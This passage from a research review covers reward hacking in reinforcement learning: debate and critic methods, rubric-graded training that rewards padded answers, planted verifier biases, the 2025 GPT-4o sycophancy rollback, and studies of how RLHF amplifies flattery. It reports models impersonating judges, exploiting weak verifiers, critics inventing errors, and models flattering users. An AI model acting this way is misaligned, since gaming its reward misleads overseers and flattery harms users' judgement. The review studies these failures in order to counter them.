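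Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had more success with debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, they asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether a market for supersonic passenger flights had ever existed. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

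Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition, where a single copy argued for one claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The opposing argument therefore seems to have caused the improvement. The one-sided condition is meant to represent supervision under RLHF and resembles Wen and colleagues' reading task, in which raters saw an argument for only one answer.

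The improvement is still modest. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards, which would leave 39 still wrong. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of this involved training, so the debaters could not learn which arguments work on these judges.

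A single critique may help a judge as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested language models as judges of programs and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

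In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing both conditions before relying on a critic. They acknowledge that five combinations are few, but the advice also makes sense for human raters, because a critic that misses the same subtle fallacies as the rater is of little help.

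Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a critic during reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of human raters (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to act as both solver and critic. If the judge voted for a solution with frequency r, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r, so the critic gained by exposing mistakes.

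Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The solver was a capable model that could see the whole problem, and the judge could read the whole solution. This is relevant to the dispute over truncated passages because it shows that a model can learn to persuade a weaker judge even when neither is missing information.

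With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded by an exact answer checker. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more than the 2.1-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so the failure they prevented was a reward-model failure. Their method would transfer to an approval failure only if human raters use criticism at least as well as Flash Lite did. Researchers could test this directly by collecting verdicts from raters who have a critic's help, training a model on those verdicts, and checking whether new raters approve fewer wrong answers than raters did in Wen and colleagues' study.

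Such a test would also have to check the critic's behavior. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every exchange because it wrote at length and the judge mistook length for substance. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed errors that weren't there, even though it was prompted to confirm correct solutions. A critic like that could lead human raters to approve fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

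## Rubrics graded by a language model

In rubric training, a verifier gives a yes or no on each criterion in the prompt's rubric. The reward is the weighted share of the points that the answer earns, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe what the answer should do, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid.

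Suppose a rubric for the message "My baby has a fever" gives 5 points for telling the parents of a very young baby to get medical help at once, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature and −4 for recommending aspirin. One answer lists the warning signs and explains how to take a temperature, but omits the urgent advice. It also earns 4 points for not recommending aspirin, so it scores (3 + 2 + 4) / 14, or about 0.64. Another answer gives only the urgent advice and gets the same score, (5 + 4) / 14.

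The verifier might count the first answer's suggestion to call a doctor "if you are worried" as the urgent advice and raise the answer's score to 1, which would be a reward-model failure. Even without that error, 0.64 may be too high for an answer that leaves out what the parents most needed to know, and that would be an approval failure.

### Grading the same answers with and without the rubric

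Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured these two errors separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each field they trained the model twice with the same settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

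The reference was a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

To isolate the verifier's errors, the panel graded the trained model's answers against the same rubrics the verifier had used. The prompts, answers and criteria were identical, so any difference in grades came from the graders and estimates R_train − R_human. To find what the rubrics left out, the three models then compared answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. If removing the rubric changes the verdict, the rubric probably departs from intended quality, which is the R_human − R* part of the error.

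### Credits that the panel rejected

A rising reward mixes real improvement with points that the model hasn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated how much of that credit the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. If the new credits are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 40 of those points, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count a credit that only two members reject.

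With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak medical verifier raised the rate by a similar amount, about 25 points.

Because the rate is a share, it also rises when a model stops making real improvements but keeps gaining undeserved credits at the same pace. This probably explains part of the increase. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then drifted down to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising.

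The model trained with the strong verifier also did better on an outside test, HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, although their published scores give 19%.

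The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had labelled, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members that were correcting it. Some of the 15% to 28% of credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The contrast between the two verifiers is more reliable than either rate alone, since GPT-4o-mini also agreed less with the experts (76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science).

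GPT-5.4 then described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited the answer with something it had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

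The grading instructions required the verifier to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part, except that the answer didn't need to cover every item in a list introduced by a phrase such as "for example". Most passes for partly met criteria were therefore errors, not lenient grading. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might help with either verifier, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

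### A warning sign that needs no judge

Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in its prompt, draw ten answers to each of 300 questions, and check how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

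Δ = average of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can read the rubric, which are much better by the panel's standard. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the highest score it reached in training when the rubric wasn't in its prompt.

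Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The verifier's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop early. In the weak medical runs, the gap's peak was a better stopping point, but only slightly. Stopping at the verifier's peak left the panel score at most 1.81% below its best, compared with 0.13% for the gap's peak.

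The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. A model that has fully learned a flawed rubric will have a gap near zero. In the strong-verifier runs, the gap kept shrinking while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

With the strong verifier in medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same judges without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. On 432 prompts neither method produced a tie, and on 304 of these the rubric favoured the trained model while the judges without it favoured the base model. Without the rubric, they scored the answers from 1 to 7 as follows:

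| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training, the model's answers were about 5,800 characters long instead of 2,100. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because of what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6%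 to 49.6%.

The model doesn't see the rubric while it answers, so adding material is likely to raise its score. Any extra fact might match a criterion, and very few criteria deduct points for extra facts. Rubric writers will find this hard to avoid, because they can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

Using the strong verifier instead of the weak one removed about 58% of the loss in overall quality in medicine and 81% in science. The medical model's quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, while the science model's fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures come from a comparison of all four runs and differ slightly from those in the table. The rubrics can't account for all of the remaining loss, since the strong verifier still made mistakes.

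The reversal may be smaller than it looks. The judges without the rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring their share of all claims. When the model met more of the criteria that asked it to include something, its answers contained more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. An answer with three times as many claims could therefore lose points for correctness even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong.

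On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and judges without a rubric preferred the base model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. The effect is in the same direction, but its size depends on the questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also describe their evidence on the cause as correlational. They didn't run the obvious test, which would be to retrain the model on rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid.

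### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal over three training runs per method, but attributed much of it to the weighted sum. As in the fever example, an answer that misses a critical point can make up the lost score with several easy ones.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, and a single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave its answers two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum increased coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about the baby with a fever, the trained model wrote a 10,900-character answer that failed both physician criteria.

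The ProRubric paper then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they were combined into a score. In one version, related criteria formed a group that earned points only if the answer met all of them. In another, the verifier read the whole list and gave a single score. The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

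| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, single score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single score recovered 38%. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of it, so length was more a symptom of the problem than the cause.

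The experimenters also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. These edits test the reward directly, so they are better evidence about the incentive than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, at least for medical rubrics.

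A faulty sum fits better as an approval failure than as a reward-code failure, even though code does the adding, because a careful person who graded the answer and added up the points by hand would get the same reward. The weights and the rule for combining them are part of the rubric, and here the rule permits trade-offs that no doctor would accept. The developer can still fix it by changing the formula, without rewriting any criteria.

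Even with ProRubric, appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds points across groups, and the model trained with it gave answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Missing criteria may account for some of the remaining loss, so the result doesn't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

Fine-tuning the same model to imitate RubricHub's example responses raised its appropriateness score to 66.3, higher than any of these rewards achieved, with a HealthBench result about equal to ProRubric's. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5 to 6 points on two exams, MedQA and GPQA, where ProRubric's scores held steady or improved.

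The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with judges that don't use a rubric. In medicine, two such judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. Given this disagreement, a claim that rubric training made science answers worse needs support from human judges.

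### Planting a known bias in the verifier

A real verifier has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they choose the bias themselves:

training reward = clean score + α·b

An ordinary model judge with a rubric gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and to 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Self-praise and a flattering tone have appeared in real rubric training, so the biases are plausible, although a bonus this large and consistent is probably unrealistic.

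Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and medical conversation. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in medical conversation, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features by chance.

The time before exploitation began varied widely, from about 68 steps for blessings in medicine to 460 steps for self-praise in medicine and 478 in instruction following. Exploitation tended to begin early for features that were more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. For example, the odds that an instruction-following answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for good answers as for bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53. Ordinary training on good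 answers seems to spread features that are more common in those answers before the bonus for them matters much, though six runs are limited evidence for a general rule.

Self-praise did the most harm. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. With the favoured words and the blessings, the score still rose, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

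CHERRL deliberately produces a reward-model failure, because nothing in the rubric justifies the bonus. This makes it useful for testing ways to catch verifier errors, but not for finding omissions in a rubric, because those would distort the clean score too. Wang and colleagues used it to test an AI agent that estimates when exploitation began by reading training logs, without access to the clean score. The agent's best version was off by a total of 120 steps across six runs. Simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of those runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent also doesn't repair anything it finds.

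*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a method meant to give the verifier fewer chances to err. The method uses ordinary code to check criteria where possible and, for each remaining criterion, gives the verifier only the context needed to judge it. This should make the verifier harder to fool. However, if a coded check is wrong, the developer has replaced a reward-model failure with a reward-code failure.

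### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric and the verifier but removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, always leaving at least three. Within a step, the same criteria apply to all answers to a prompt, because the training algorithm compares those answers with one another. Since a criterion such as "well-organized" is sometimes removed, a model can no longer reliably earn points for it by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

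On average, the reduced rubric moves the model in the same direction as the full rubric. Dropout mainly adds noise, most of all to answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested them on separate medical and science benchmarks. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with learned reward models. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's averages over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and the stronger judge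 rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical score | Medical overclaimed | Science score | Science overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, with half of the criteria dropped, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave 27.7%, worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained at each step. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, at 27.0%.

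The medical gain may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The two dropout runs differ by 3.1 points, which is more than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. Chance is less likely to explain the 7-point gain in science, but that experiment also needs repeating.

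A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently half of the time, at least one remains 75% of the time and keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half of the time. Block Dropout scored higher in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, but for the medical model they trained twice, they compared only the later runs (25.9% against 23.1%). In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher (26.2% against 25.1%).

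The benefit concerns the verifier, whatever its true size. If no criterion in the full rubric penalises padding or false claims, no random subset of its criteria will either.

### Adding criteria during training

Omissions in a rubric call for new criteria, but some omissions become apparent only once the model has started to exploit the existing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, eight answers from the current model are paired with eight from a control model (either the initial model or the one from the previous step). OpenAI's o3-mini identifies differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, usually about eight after duplicates are removed.

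One example is a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide, which gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks. Comparing it with an answer that lacks the remark reveals the padding, which a new criterion can then address.

They also give a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do:

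‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_missing‖₁

The left side is the distance between the update that true quality would produce and the one the rubric produces. On the right, the first factor depends on the model and the second is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding missing criteria lowers the bound on the error. The bound assumes that the verifier grades correctly and that true quality is a weighted sum. The exploitation rates cast doubt on the first assumption, and the medical experiments with grouped criteria cast doubt on the second.

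Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training with fixed rubrics written by people raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 30.0% to 46.4%. The rate stayed at about 28% when corrected for answer length, which fits the suspicion that rubrics reward longer answers. Adding criteria during training raised the uncorrected rate to 55.0% and the corrected rate to 30.4% with the previous step's model as the control, or to 54.0% and 31.5% with the initial model as the control. Most of the extra wins disappear after the length correction, but a small improvement remains. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 36.2% with fixed rubrics and at most 38.1% with added criteria.

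Some of the new criteria required the model to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", a kind of rule that was scarce in the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues. Revising criteria during training is therefore the most direct of these remedies for an approval failure caused by missing criteria. But it works only if the comparison model detects the fault. If the current model and the control make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A verifier that misreads the old criteria can also misread the new ones.

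Later systems revise the reward in other ways. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the criteria alongside the model that answers, so that the criteria become more demanding as the answers improve. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the wider reward system and tracks separately whether its scores are valid and whether they cover enough. In a role-playing test, Qwen3-8B scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training on ordinary rubric rewards and 66.4 with EvoRS. On writing tasks, signs of reward hacking increased under fixed rubrics and under an earlier method that changed its rubrics during training, but remained lower with EvoRS. The component that revised the reward had no access to the categories used to count these signs, so it couldn't have written criteria to match them.

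## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Unlike a rubric, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a ChatGPT reply come with no criterion, so a thumbs-up can mean that the reply was correct or only that it was pleasant to read. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the reward for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in an update that it withdrew within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected or questioned them.

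OpenAI gave the sequence of events in the fuller of its two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour did not meet its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

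OpenAI trains GPT-4o with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

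OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured. It also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A few days earlier, the company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

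Before launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. According to OpenAI, its A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward also used thumbs ratings, so if users were approving of flattery, their approval would have improved the test results too.

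### Approval, exaggeration or weighting

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Three explanations could account for a reward that favored it anyway. Users may have approved of flattery, which would be an approval failure. A model trained to predict their clicks may have exaggerated how much they liked it, which would be a reward-model failure. Or OpenAI may have given the signals the wrong weights. That would be closest to a reward-code failure, because OpenAI's chosen formula would have added the signals correctly and still rewarded the wrong replies.

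To see how the explanations interact, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 and a frank one 0.7, while users would score them 0.8 and 0.5.

| How the signals combine | Flattering reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, users' verdicts copied accurately | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| User feedback weighted at 0.7, primary signal at 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Equal weights, users' verdict on flattery copied as 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

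Either a change of weights or an exaggerated prediction is enough to give the flattering reply the higher reward. The weights matter here only because the two signals disagree. If users had also preferred the frank reply, it would have scored higher with any positive weights. A weighting mistake therefore explains how flattery gained influence over the reward, but not why any signal favoured it.

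The evidence for user approval as the cause is the A/B test and OpenAI's remark that feedback can favour agreeable replies. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* adds a second-hand account from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, who said that developers deliberately trained sycophantic behaviour through RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. The complaints after the full release don't rule out this explanation, because users may enjoy a single flattering reply but tire of flattery over time, which fits OpenAI's comment about short-term feedback. If so, the clicks accurately recorded what users thought of single replies, but not what they thought of the model after a week.

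Evidence for exaggeration is much weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned clicks into rewards. Training generates new replies that no user has rated, so some learned model presumably predicted the ratings, and such models drift from the judgements they copy. But real users tried the finished model in the A/B test and seemed to like it. If the predictor had mainly rewarded replies that users disliked, the test should have gone badly. A small test could still miss a milder exaggeration, especially one confined to a few kinds of conversation.

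OpenAI directly supports the weighting explanation, although it states it as a belief and publishes no weights. This explanation is also compatible with the other two. The second post most naturally suggests that users did approve of some flattery and that the update gave their approval too much influence.

OpenAI probably has data that could settle the question. Users' ratings of matched flattering and frank replies would show what they approved of, and the predictor's scores for the same replies would show whether it overestimated their approval of flattery. To test the reward weights, OpenAI could repeat the training with the old weights, or without the thumbs signal, and measure sycophancy each time. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may have already done some of these runs, but it may not have looked for sycophancy in them because it had no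 evaluation for it.

### How much people prefer agreement

Outside OpenAI, the early study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the same bias in public preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) did with the same data.

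Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability. Because raters rewarded both, a developer can't tell from the data alone which will prevail when they conflict.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised replies against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added a dialogue before each prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, the same preference model selected more truthful replies, so it must have had some of the information it needed to prefer them. This suggests that at least part of the fault lay in the criterion it had learned, which was broadly which reply was better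 overall.

However, a good assistant should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The model agreed with the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time on a set of 299 replies. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

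| Dataset | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. When people did prefer the more agreeable reply, the claim it agreed with often deserved agreement. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured replies that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, while the annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries, slightly favoured replies that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure matters. Chatbot Arena's users pick the reply they personally like, much as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Chatbot Arena is probably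 the best guide of the three to the GPT-4o feedback.

Their experiments are also relevant to OpenAI's remark about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This increase occurred without further training, so changing the reward wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Preference datasets record which reply people chose but not how the reply affected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum in which the community had ruled that the poster was in the wrong.

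Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The affirming replies made people 25% to 62% surer that they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants still rated those replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, as The Decoder reports, and were 13% more willing to use the model again.

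No reward model was involved in these people's ratings, so the experiments support the approval explanation more directly than anything OpenAI has published. They show that people can approve of a reply that makes their judgement worse, at least when measured against the verdict of outsiders. Extra time wouldn't obviously help these participants, though it might have helped the raters who approved wrong answers about passages they couldn't finish reading. The participants in the live chats knew their own conflicts well, and many who received affirmation described the model as objective or fair.

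The findings of Cheng and colleagues have limits as evidence about GPT-4o. They collected ratings on scales rather than clicks, their participants were all in the United States, and the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of one community. The study also had no neutral condition, so participants' dislike of criticism could explain part of the difference in ratings.

After the incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If it measures satisfaction by whether people return, Cheng and colleagues' result on willingness to return suggests that flattery could do well on that measure too.

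### When optimisation increases agreement

A preference of a few percentage points seems too small to explain a model that flatters everyone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with it. They take prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and let A equal 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As in the drawer experiment, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each reply's starting probability by an exponential of its reward r, written here as e^(βr). This β measures how strongly training optimises the reward, so it is the inverse of Luo and colleagues' β. The change in the agreement rate is then exactly

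Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

with both quantities computed under the starting model. The denominator is always positive. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreement covaries, among the starting model's own replies, with the exponentiated reward.

Suppose r is 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them, and β = 1. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or about 0.361, and the denominator is 0.3e + 0.7, or about 1.515. Their ratio is about 0.238, so the agreement rate rises from 30% to about 54%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 2.7%.

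| Starting agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

The starting rate matters because the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the model nearly always gives the same kind of reply. A model that reliably corrects a false belief produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce. The last column shows that this protection fails under strong optimisation.

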